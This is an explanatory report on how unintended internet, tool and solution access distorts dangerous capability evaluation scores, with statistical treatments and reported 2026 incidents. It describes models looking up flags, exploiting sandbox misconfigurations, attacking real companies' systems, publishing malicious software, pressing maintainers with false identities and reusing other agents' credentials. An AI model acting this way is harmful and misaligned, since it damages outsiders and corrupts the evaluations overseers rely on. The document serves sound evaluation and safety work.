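# Unintended internet, tool and solution access in dangerous capability evaluations

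## What dangerous capability evaluations measure and what counts as unintended access

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a major cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests on new models, as do government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. An error in the score can therefore lead a developer to put too few safeguards on a dangerous model or unnecessary restrictions on a harmless one.

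During such a test, a model sometimes finds a network, tool, file or answer that the evaluators did not mean to provide, which is called unintended access. It can harm outsiders if the model reaches real systems, and the score may no longer reflect the ability the evaluators set out to test.

### How a test becomes a number

An evaluation consists of tasks, and a run is one attempt by a model at one task. In cyber tests, the model usually works in a loop. It writes a command, software executes the command on a computer set aside for the test, and the model receives the output and writes the next command. The run ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. Evaluators store a transcript of the run, which contains the messages, the tool calls, their outputs and, where available, the model's written reasoning.

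A standard cyber task is the capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the model must retrieve a secret string, the flag, from a system set up for the purpose. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of these tasks from competitions for human hackers. In one of them, MOTP, the model receives the source code of a small login website and the address of a server that runs it. One file reveals the username and password, and another contains a bug that lets a visitor bypass the one-time-password check. The model's copy of the code has a dummy flag, and the real one is only on the server, so the model has to break in to get it. This is the intended route, the way of solving the task that the evaluators wanted to measure.

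A scoring program then compares the model's answer with the real flag and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The program has no information about how the model got the flag, so it gives a flag copied from a web page the same score as one taken from the server.

Single runs are noisy, so evaluators repeat them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, on more than 100 public capture-the-flag tasks. OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with common hacking tools and ran each task 16 times. The usual estimate of pass@k from n runs with c successes is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. One success in 16 runs gives a pass@12 of 0.75, against a plain success rate of about 0.06. Pass@12 is therefore useful for estimating what a patient attacker could get out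 of a model, but a single run in which the model looked up the flag can raise a task's score from 0 to 0.75.

The last step, comparing the score with a threshold, is less exact than calculating the score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places a model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if the model meets either of two conditions. One is that it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. The other is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. No percentage of captured flags translates directly into either condition, so the scores serve as evidence for a judgment about whether the model meets one.

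Biology evaluations more often set a score for the model to beat. One common type tests whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts write such a question. They take a working protocol, introduce one error, such as a changed incubation temperature, describe the failed experiment that would result, and ask which error explains the failure. The question is harmless, but it tests the practical knowledge that OpenAI regards as a main bottleneck for a novice who wants to make a known biological threat.

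OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 108 questions from an earlier set of this kind, rewritten for short answers. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs answer them and used the 80th-percentile expert's score, 54%, as an "indicative threshold". Astra scored 41%, or 45% if refusals count as successes. It passed the threshold on OpenAI's three other tests for the same level of biological risk, though on one of them only after the adjustment for refusals, and OpenAI decided to treat it as having reached that level. OpenAI added that uplift trials, which compare people who have AI help with people who do not, might still change the conclusion.

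### A score assumes a level of access

A model can get very different results on the same task depending on what the evaluators provide. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI deliberately varied the help it gave models in a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. This range imitated a small online shop. The models received the goal and a login key, those two plus a rough plan, or part of the code for a solution. No model succeeded in the first two conditions, but three succeeded with high accuracy when given the partial code. Whether a model can take over the network can therefore be answered only for a specified set of network access, tools, files and time.

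Evaluators want to know what an attacker could achieve with a model, and an attacker would not limit it to a few resources. They therefore try to draw out the model's full ability, a practice known as elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of testing with the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and of treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that a pass rate alone gives no indication of how many more tasks the model might solve after further engineering work.

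Too little access is therefore also a measurement error. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that models used the internet mostly to install software packages and, in cyber tasks, also to read documentation or consult a public database of factored numbers, all of which human specialists do. CAISI decided to allow no internet access in coding tests, and to allow package installation and a list of approved sites in cyber tests. It also learned that it had been running one well-known coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It found this out from other groups' transcripts because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow access.

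Without a written statement of access, it can be hard to say whether access to a resource was unintended. Some of the protocols behind questions like the troubleshooting one are public, so a model with a search tool might find the original and spot the planted error by comparing the two. A scientist with a failed experiment might do the same. Finding the original undermines a test of what the model knows, but it may be part of the skill being tested if the evaluators want to measure how well a model with a search tool can help in a laboratory.

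### Where unintended access comes from

The simplest source of unintended access is an open network path. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company told its models they had no internet access, while a misconfiguration at Irregular, a testing partner, left a live connection. OpenAI (2026) reported the same kind of fault in Irregular's tests of OpenAI models.

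Public write-ups of old challenges are a second source. Competitors often publish their solutions, so many Cybench tasks have walkthroughs online, some of which include the flag. CAISI found runs in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 retrieved these walkthroughs and passed. Question sets have the same weakness. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark and found that Google's Gemini Deep Research had opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them.

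Closing the network does not help if the answer is in the test files. CAISI's examples include solution files left in the environment, a Cybench flag in a configuration file, and the version history of a software project, where a model can read how programmers later fixed the bug it is supposed to fix. A leak can also narrow the problem without giving away the answer. In one of OpenAI's protein-design tests, the model had to pick out which of five candidate molecules would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of Astra worked out that there was exactly one, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true".

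Unplanned tools and credentials, and the work of other agents, are harder to anticipate because they may not exist when evaluators design the test. An unplanned credential can also come from another agent. During range runs at AISI in July 2026, an OpenAI model reused an access token that another developer's model had left in public view. Evaluators usually treat runs as independent trials, but runs are not independent if one can use what another left behind.

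### Reachable, used, decisive

A model can have access to a resource during a run without using it, and can use it without that use determining its score. Incident reports often give a number for only one of these stages, so it is useful to check which one.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Six of them belonged to the incidents it reported, in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These two figures don't show how many runs used the internet at all, how many flags were won through it, or how many scores were wrong.

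An affected run is one in which the model used unintended access, whether or not this helped it pass. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, CAISI found two runs in which o3 looked up a later version of the code and passed with its help. CAISI also found runs in which Anthropic's Opus 4 read later changes in a project's history, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on. Those runs were affected, but there is no sign that the access decided the outcome.

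A use is decisive if the model would have failed without it, which the transcript of one run can rarely prove. For example, in data from Wang and colleagues, the agent Tongyi Deep Research correctly answered 97.5% of the questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, for which it had retrieved a page with both question and answer. Without web search, it still answered 72.5% of the whole set correctly. If the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest, it would have answered most of them correctly anyway. Where it had found the question's text without the answer, its accuracy was only 61.7%, perhaps because it searches longest on the questions it finds hardest.

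Unintended access can cause inflation or masking of a result. Inflation means the recorded score is higher than the model would have earned by the intended route. Masking means the recorded score is lower than that, or the record no longer shows what the model would have earned.

### What unintended access is not

A model may know an answer because the test was in its training data. This can look the same as looking the answer up, but the model has accessed nothing during the run, so blocking network access will not prevent it. CAISI distinguishes this from "solution contamination", its term for solving a task with information that reveals the answer and would not be available in the setting the test imitates. Solution contamination can happen even when the test is newer than the model. Others use the word less strictly. OpenAI, for example, uses "contamination" for answers that a model finds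 by browsing.

Grader gaming means getting a pass from the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a model must exploit a particular known vulnerability. The scorer checks for an effect on the target server, which in some tasks is that the server has stopped responding. Several models overloaded the server instead of exploiting the vulnerability. They used only the access they had, and the flaw was in the scoring rule.

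Internet access that evaluators grant on purpose is harder to classify. AISI allowed internet access in its July 2026 range runs so that agents could download tools, and some agents directed actions at real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) rightly separates that episode from the misconfiguration at Irregular, since AISI had meant to provide the connection. To judge whether a score is valid, though, evaluators have to ask whether they intended to provide each resource the model used. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that models could install the software they needed, but o3 also used it to read the finished fix, which CAISI had not intended to provide.

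### Two definitions of cheating

Much of the evidence on unintended access comes from studies of "cheating", which the government institutes CAISI and AISI define differently. Writing for CAISI, Hamin and Edelman say evaluation cheating occurs when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it, and solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide it into solution contamination and grader gaming. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules" that a model takes to reach its goal through a shortcut or unintended solution.

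CAISI's definition of cheating requires that the model solve the task, while AISI's includes attempts. A model that searches for a forbidden walkthrough, finds nothing and fails has cheated only by AISI's definition. AISI can therefore report both that every model it examined attempted to cheat and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating inflated its published results. CAISI reports successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench transcripts. Because the definitions differ, the two institutes' figures are not directly comparable. Both institutes describe their counts as lower bounds.

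The definitions also give different results when the rules are flawed. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench prohibited looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, although its staff thought it reasonable to download the target's source code. A model that downloaded the code and then exploited the intended vulnerability broke a rule, which is enough to meet AISI's definition, but its score was still valid. On Cybench, CAISI had not told models that they could not look up flags online, but a successful lookup was still cheating by its own definition. By AISI's, that would depend on whether the web was within the task's scope. CAISI's definition is more useful for deciding whether to trust a score, while AISI's is better suited to studying how models behave.

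Neither definition requires an intent to deceive. AISI says its label does not necessarily imply one, and Anthropic's models had reason to think the real websites they reached were part of the exercise, because they had read in their instructions that there was no internet. The score needs the same correction even if the model thought looking up the flag was allowed, because a pass obtained that way is not evidence of hacking skill. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

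## How unintended access raises or lowers a score

Looking up a flag inflates a model's score only if the model would otherwise have failed. The size of the error therefore depends on how the model would have performed in the same runs without the unintended access.

### The error formula

Let c be the share of runs that are affected, s the success rate recorded in those runs, and p the rate at which the same runs would have succeeded by the intended route. Let q be the success rate in the unaffected runs. The recorded score is (1 − c)q + cs, while the score the evaluators wanted is (1 − c)q + cp. The difference between them is:

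error = c(s − p)

The error is called inflation when the score, s, is above its correct value, p, and masking when it is below. Shortcuts that succeed cause inflation, while those that fail, or that evaluators mark as failures, cause masking. If s equals p, the score is right even if every run was affected.

Evaluators can estimate c and s from transcripts, but they can't observe p because each run happens only once. Repeating the test with the access closed gives a success rate for new runs, which may differ from the original ones. The exception is a task that no model can solve honestly, where p is zero and every pass inflates the score. CAISI's *Background* mentions researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated on these in most cases.

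The formula also gives an upper limit on inflation. Since p cannot be negative, the error is at most cs, the share of all runs that passed with the help of unintended access. CAISI put this share at 0.3% for Cybench, so the cheating it detected raised the pooled pass rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. The limit for a single model can be higher, because three of the four detected cases came from GPT-5.

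Educational testing has had names for both errors for decades. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) discusses "construct-irrelevant variance", or score differences that come from something other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, for example when some readers already know the passage in a reading test. Irrelevant difficulty makes them too low, for example when a history test is so hard to read that weak readers cannot show what they know. Messick treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, so the same score can support one conclusion but not another.

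### How a score ends up too low

One way unintended access can cause masking is by leading a model to spend its limited steps or time on a dead end, which leaves less for the task. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that o3 sometimes installed a later version of the software it was supposed to fix and tried to make the tests use that version, which never worked. Because s is zero here, the error is −cp, so such runs can lower the score but never raise it.

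A failed shortcut lowers a score only if the model would have passed without trying it. All the models CAISI examined tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. Guessing uses no unintended access, but it shows that a failed shortcut can waste very little effort, since a wrong guess may take only one step. A model may also try a shortcut only after the intended route has failed. It was then unlikely to pass anyway, so the wasted effort makes little difference.

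A model can also attack the wrong target. In four of the runs that Anthropic reported, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target and mistook a real company's system for it. Breaking into that system would not normally lead to a flag hidden in the simulation, so the model could hack the system and still fail the task. The break-in is also weak evidence of ability because, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the real site lacked several common protections and most frontier models could easily exploit it. Irregular also reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At that rate, they could change an overall pass rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, although the effect on the one scenario where they happened could be larger.

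Because of runs like these, p should be defined for the task as the evaluators designed it. If a fault makes the simulated target unreachable, no model can pass by the intended route, and p is zero in the environment as it actually was. But failing a broken task is not evidence of inability. AISI had a case like this, in which a configuration error made a cyber task impossible to solve.

Evaluators themselves cause masking when they disqualify a run in which the model could have succeeded legitimately. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, normally marks cheating attempts as failures. Similarly, under CAISI's new rules for CVE-Bench, if a model crashes the server without using the specified vulnerability, the task ends and the attempt counts as a failure. Under such a rule, a model that opens a walkthrough after working out the attack gets the same zero as one that had no idea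 how to proceed. The rule is useful because it removes the reward for cheating and because, as CAISI points out, loopholes otherwise disadvantage models that respect the intent of the instructions. But the resulting score underestimates the model's ability by cp.

Finally, a model that finds the answer online can end the run before showing what it can do. If it submits a flag it found through a web search, the transcript contains no break-in. The recorded pass may overstate the model's ability, but the run provides no evidence of whether the model could have broken in without the search.

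A wrong early answer directly lowers the score. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, saw early stopping from a different cause when it tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI on two unpublished biology question sets. During the tests, the agent apparently changed and began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, instead of a long chain of searches and calculations. It then scored below o3, an older model. SecureBio attributed the drop to the change, though it used only ten questions from each set.

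### Three ways to score an affected run

Suppose evaluators make 40 runs and the model passes 22 of them. The transcripts show that it used a found answer in 6 of the passes. In 3 other runs, it tried a shortcut and failed the task. The share of runs affected, c, is therefore 9/40, or 22.5%, and the share of affected runs that passed, s, is 6/9, or 67%. The other 31 runs include 16 passes. The evaluators can keep the affected runs with their recorded results, mark them all as failures, or drop them.

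| Treatment | Calculation | Score | Value of p at which the score is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as recorded | 22/40 | 55% | 67% |
| Mark as failures | 16/40 | 40% | 0% |
| Drop | 16/31 | 52% | 52% |

Each way of treating the nine runs assumes something about p. Counting them assumes that the shortcuts made no difference on balance. Marking them as failures assumes that the model would have failed all nine without the shortcuts. Dropping them assumes that it would have succeeded in them as often as it did in the other 31.

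Evaluators often choose between these treatments for practical reasons. CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs when rule-breaking is rare, and using an automatic judge to mark them as failures when it is common and affects many tasks. The choice hardly affects the score if c is very small, but in the example it changes the score by 15 points.

Dropping the affected runs avoids a verdict on them, but it assumes that their results are what statisticians call "missing at random", meaning that whether a result is missing has nothing to do with what it would have been. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is particularly doubtful here because the model has more reason to look for a shortcut when it is stuck.

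Suppose that half of the 40 runs were on easy tasks and half on hard ones, and that all 9 affected runs were on hard tasks. The model passed 14 of the 20 easy runs and 2 of the 11 unaffected hard runs. Dropping the affected runs still gives 16/31, or 52%, but it makes the test easier, because easy tasks now make up almost two thirds of the remaining runs. If the affected runs would have succeeded as often as the other hard runs without the unintended access, the true score is about 44%.

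They can correct for this by calculating a success rate for each group of tasks and weighting the groups as in the original test, which gives 44% in the example. But the correction needs some unaffected runs in every group. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. The estimated length of task the model could complete half the time was about 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated those attempts. Weighting also doesn't help if the model turns to shortcuts when a run is already going badly, because the remaining runs of that task are then the ones that went well.

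OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports many attempts in which deep research, a browsing agent, read crucial steps or whole flags in write-ups of the hacking challenge it was trying to solve. Dropping these attempts instead of counting them lowered the success rate from 62.9% to 59.1% on high-school challenges, from 56.8% to 39% on collegiate ones and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones. OpenAI had to report plain success rates instead of its usual pass@12 because some challenges no longer had 12 valid attempts.

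The three relative falls are 6%, 31% and 40%, so affected attempts contributed a larger part of the score on harder challenges. The model may not have used shortcuts more often on those challenges, because when few attempts succeed without a shortcut, each pass that used one makes up a larger share of the passes. If OpenAI averaged over attempts, the smallest shares of affected attempts that fit its figures are about 9%, 29% and 14%, which do not rise steadily with difficulty.

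OpenAI also ran the agent without browsing, and the success rates were within the margin of error of those it had obtained by dropping the affected attempts. This is good evidence that dropping those attempts did not distort the result much in this case, though OpenAI needed the second set of runs to show this.

### Bounds and thresholds

Without such a check, evaluators can still calculate how far off the score could be. Manski starts by assuming nothing about the missing results. The lowest possible success rate counts them all as failures, and the highest counts them all as successes. The gap between these rates equals the share of results that are missing. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls such limits "worst-case bounds".

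Evaluators can treat an affected run as missing data, since its recorded result does not show whether the model would have passed by the intended route. In the 40-run example, the model passed 16 runs without unintended access and could have passed anywhere from none to all of the 9 affected runs by the intended route. The true rate is therefore between 16/40 and 25/40, or 40% and 62.5%. The upper bound is higher than the recorded 55% because the model might otherwise have passed the three runs in which it tried a shortcut and failed.

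Whether this range is too wide depends on the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, the evaluators can't tell whether the model reached it. Counting the affected runs or dropping them puts the score above 50%, marking them as failures puts it below, and all three scores are possible. If the threshold is 70%, no value of p would have brought the score up to it in these runs, so the evaluators can report that the model stayed below the threshold without deciding how to treat the affected runs.

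The bounds do not account for sampling error. With 40 runs, the margin of error at the upper bound is about 15 percentage points, enough to reach past 70%. With 400 runs in the same proportions, it shrinks to about 5 points and the conclusion is secure. The bounds stay at 40% and 62.5% however many runs the evaluators add, because a similar share of the new runs will be affected. Manski's general point is that problems of this type require better data, since more of the same data will not solve them.

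OpenAI used this kind of argument for deep research. It reported that the agent did not reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity even under its "most generous estimate", which included the affected attempts. A strict upper bound would also count the failed affected attempts as passes, but this would change the score little if most affected attempts succeeded.

Assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose the evaluators assume that the affected runs would have succeeded no more often than the unaffected ones, on the grounds that models look for shortcuts when they are struggling. The upper bound in the example then falls from 62.5% to 52%, the score obtained by dropping the affected runs. Under what Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", a stronger assumption gives a more precise answer that fewer people have reason to believe. In this example, the upper bound would still be above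 a 50% threshold, so the extra assumption would not settle whether the model reaches it.

The range becomes wider if the evaluators don't know which runs are affected. *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on survey design, shows that if at most a share λ of yes-or-no records is wrong and nobody knows which, the true rate lies within λ of the recorded one. In the example, if the evaluators know only that up to 9 of the 40 results are wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from 32.5% to 77.5%. This range is twice as wide as the earlier one and includes the 70% threshold, so identifying the affected runs would have been enough to settle the result at that threshold.

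Even a careful review can miss some cases of unintended access. Anthropic later found transcripts showing internet access that its first search had missed, including one from a fourth incident. If reviewers in the example overlooked two passes that used a found answer, the lower bound drops from 40% to 35%. Evaluators who report bounds should therefore allow for undetected cases.

Comparisons between two models are more fragile than single scores. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives bounds on the difference between two treatments when some results in each group are unusable. The width of that range is the sum of the two unusable shares. Suppose a second model passes 20 of 40 runs, with no affected runs. The first model could then be anywhere from 10 points worse to 12.5 points better. If 22.5% of the second model's runs were also affected, the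 range would be 45 points wide. The same arithmetic applies to uplift trials, where unintended AI use in the comparison group can also dilute the measured effect.

A developer whose threshold lies inside the bounds still has to choose its safeguards. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means working out how far each option could fall short of the best choice and picking the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Strong safeguards impose unnecessary costs and restrictions if the model is below the threshold, while weak ones leave a dangerous model poorly protected if it is above. When the second mistake would be much worse, the rule favours treating the model as above the threshold. OpenAI made a similar choice when it applied its "High" safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, though it called this precaution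 and did not cite the rule.

### Whether finding the answer is a capability

All of this assumes that a found answer should not count. A serious objection is that attackers have the internet, and a model that finds what it needs there may be more dangerous than one that cannot. Irregular says that in its own tests, "threat scenarios lose fidelity" without internet access, because real attackers rely on it. CAISI likewise accepts that full access may be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's ability on some tasks.

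In validity theory, whether a feature of a test is a flaw can depend on what the score is for. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands a lot of reading. The reading demand is a flaw if the score is supposed to show subject knowledge, but it is legitimate if the aim is only to predict performance in a job that requires both knowledge and reading. By the same reasoning, web search belongs in a test that is supposed to predict what an attacker could do with the model, provided that search would help the attacker in the same way as it helps in the test.

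General web help meets this condition, because an attacker can read software documentation, learn a technique or study how somebody solved a similar problem. OpenAI does not count it as contamination when a model looks for a solution and finds only write-ups of other challenges. OpenAI says that browsing improved performance on 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions because the model found useful information but no earlier solutions. A test without browsing would have understated what the model could do for a user with an internet connection.

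A published solution to the exact task is different, because an attacker facing a new target would not have one. CAISI gives the example of software repair, where a programmer cannot see how someone else will later fix the same bug. The flag is an even clearer case, because it is a string invented for scoring and is of no use to an attacker.

Deep research solved 91% of collegiate challenges with browsing and 55% without, given 12 attempts at each. Once OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions, browsing no longer gave a significant advantage on the plain success rate. Nearly all of the apparent benefit came from pages about the same challenges, so the 91% is a poor prediction of how the model would do, even with internet access, against a target that nobody has written about.

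Finding an obscure page takes skill, and evaluators can measure that skill directly. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten difficult biology questions that depended mainly on a thorough literature search, some of which required information from a single publication. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Search was the intended way to answer these questions, so the result is evidence of ability. Finding a walkthrough for a well-known hacking exercise is weaker evidence of danger, partly because an attacker could often find the same page with an ordinary search engine.

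The hardest cases involve known vulnerabilities. Many real systems run outdated software, and an attacker may find working attack code for it online. CAISI's revised rules for CVE-Bench let a model download the target's source code but forbid it to look up detailed analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. This is reasonable if the test is meant to show whether the model can develop an attack from a description. But if the concern is attacks on outdated systems, the rule removes help that a real attacker would have, and the score may be too low. Evaluators could run the test with and without this rule and report the scores separately.

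## Reported incidents and what they did to the results

Several developers and testers reported incidents in 2026 in which models under test acted against real systems. They published the reports mainly because the models had harmed or could have harmed outsiders, and they wrote little about scores. The effect on a score depends on details such as whether the simulated target was working and how much of the run the model spent on that target.

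### The Irregular test environment

Anthropic and OpenAI both had their models tested on capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular. The tasks were supposed to run without internet access, and the models were told they had none, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Anthropic's prompts also did not limit where a model could look for the flag.

One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular invented a name for the company and did not notice that it matched a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the internal addresses of the simulated target, but in a handful of runs models went to the real domain instead. OpenAI reports that one of its models exploited a basic weakness in the real website and used credentials it found to operate the site. OpenAI does not say whether the model had already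 failed against the simulated target, so its account doesn't show how going to the real site affected the score.

Anthropic gives much more detail. Its July report covered six runs, and in September it added a seventh, from January 2026. The seven runs involved four models:

| Model | State of the simulated target | What the model did next | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Working, but the model could not get the flag | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name | The real site stopped responding |
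| Internal research model | Shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped its attack |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Unreachable after a mistake by the model | Broke into an unrelated system | The model used up its token budget |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No fault reported | Published malicious software on a public registry and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

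The endings for Opus 4.7 come from the run that Anthropic studied most closely, though it describes the four runs as largely similar. Anthropic doesn't report a captured flag in any of the seven runs. If all seven counted as failures, they could only have lowered a score. The size of the drop would depend on what the models would have done with the rest of their time.

Anthropic's two accounts of Opus 4.7 differ. In July, Anthropic wrote that the model had difficulty reaching the simulated target. According to the September account, it attacked that target for about 1,800 of its 2,074 actions without finding the flag, and only then looked elsewhere. Its failure to find the flag is therefore fairly good evidence that it couldn't solve the task within about 1,800 actions, since looking elsewhere took up only the last 13% of the run.

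A model that strays early in a run loses more of its chance to solve the task than one that strays late. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task over a full run and is equally likely to succeed at each action. After failing for 1,807 of 2,074 actions, it would have about a 9% chance of succeeding in the remainder. The internal research model lost its target at about action 486 of 1,329, when it would still have had a 36% chance. Real hacking tasks don't progress this evenly, so these percentages only illustrate the difference.

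Mythos 5 strayed earliest, reaching the real internet at about action 30 and choosing its plan by action 69 of 1,881. On the same assumption, that would leave a 49% chance. The model then spent most of the session trying to get an account on the software registry. Anthropic is unsure whether publishing a package was the intended solution but considers it plausible. If it was, the model found the right approach within 70 actions, then lost hours to obstacles, such as account registration, that a simulated registry might not have had. Its score of zero would then be very weak evidence about its ability.

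The early version of Opus 4.6's failure is harder to judge because the model caused the problem itself by giving two machines the same network address. A real attacker can also cut off a target by mistake, so the model is partly responsible. However, it recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to use the command for ending the run. The command did not work because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried to give up seven more times, and the rest of the run did not measure anything the evaluators wanted to test.

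These cases support masking at least as much as inflation, but seven runs are too few to have noticeably changed an overall pass rate. Runs in which a model used the open connection without attacking anyone are a larger source of uncertainty. A model could have read documentation, downloaded a tool or found a similar challenge, and then passed. Its score would then be too high for a test without internet access, and nobody outside would have noticed. In a separate review of its internal evaluations, Anthropic found "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of", none of which led to outside systems being compromised. Anthropic does not say how many runs were affected or whether any of them passed.

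### Two accounts of the same fault

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic's review in July. Irregular also describes the access as unintentional, but adds that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for realism.

These explanations imply different mistakes, which affect scores differently. If a test should be closed, the network setup is wrong and any help from the internet is unintended. If it should be open, the prompt is wrong, and a model that believes the prompt may not look up things it was allowed to use. Irregular agrees that the access was unintended in these runs, so its point about realism does not make their scores valid. That point does support deciding on the access before each test and writing it down, which Irregular now plans to do more clearly with its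 customers.

The companies also give different accounts of how many scenarios were involved, which affects how many results need checking. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says each incident involved a different one. Correcting the company name would fix one scenario, but the name had nothing to do with the runs of Mythos 5 or the internal research model. The same open connection could have affected the score of any scenario that ran with it.

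Irregular says the incident shows nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities. That is reasonable for the poorly protected site with the matching name, and Anthropic also calls the techniques basic.

It is less convincing for Mythos 5, whose run Irregular does not discuss in detail. The model worked around a long series of obstacles before it got its software onto the registry, and a pass-or-fail score for the flag records none of this. The run is some evidence of the model's persistence on long tasks, which matters for judging whether a model could carry out an attack without human help.

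### AISI's range runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the internet connection was deliberate. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one to compare the two. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of scope. It did not explain what agents were allowed to do on the internet.

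AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for the code's approval, but a maintainer refused. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), calls this an attack on a "mistaken target" because the agent appeared to think the project was connected to the task.

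Nine of the 10 runs with unsanctioned actions were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other five models had no unsanctioned actions in their 44 combined runs. The pooled rate was 8%, but the rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

There is little sign that the reported actions inflated a score. AISI reports that the most serious attempts failed, and OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were not required to complete the task. The actions could have masked substantial capability, though. If Mythos 5 failed all nine affected runs and would otherwise have passed them, its score is 21 percentage points too low. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent figure is 3 points. These are upper limits, and the actual error is unknown because AISI's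 summary gives no pass rates for the 122 runs.

Three other features of the test could have affected the results, including those of runs with no unsanctioned action. One was an error in the prompt that, in a number of runs, led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. An agent that accepted this and stopped would have broken no rules, but it would have failed a range it might have been able to solve. AISI does not say how the faulty prompts were divided between the two ranges. If most were on the new range, that range would look harder than it is.

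AISI also ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert on 28 July. This was the right decision for safety, but it cut short any run still in progress. Counting such a run as a failure would assume that the model had no chance of finishing in the time left.

The third problem is that the runs were not separate, because restarting the simulation between runs does not reset a real website. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Something similar may have happened at Irregular, where Opus 4.7 found user accounts on the real company's site that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created.

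A correct prompt might not have prevented the detours. AISI says that some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested models in simulated copies of the evaluation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. Evaluators therefore can't assume that only runs with faulty prompts lost time to detours.

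AISI (2026) has since improved how it isolates and monitors tests, and open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber evaluations. These changes make later scores harder to compare with earlier ones, because a new model that scores lower than an old one may be less capable or may have had fewer tools.

### Why failing a broken task shows nothing about ability

AISI's other misconfigured cyber task was more extreme because no model could have solved it. The model being tested tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure from an outside service and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage.

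A failed run is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if a capable model would be less likely to fail than a weak one. If a capable model passes a working task 60% of the time and a weak one passes it 5% of the time, the weak model is about 2.4 times as likely to fail a single run (0.95/0.40). If the runs are independent, it is about 76 times as likely to fail five in a row. The table compares this working task with two faulty versions of it.

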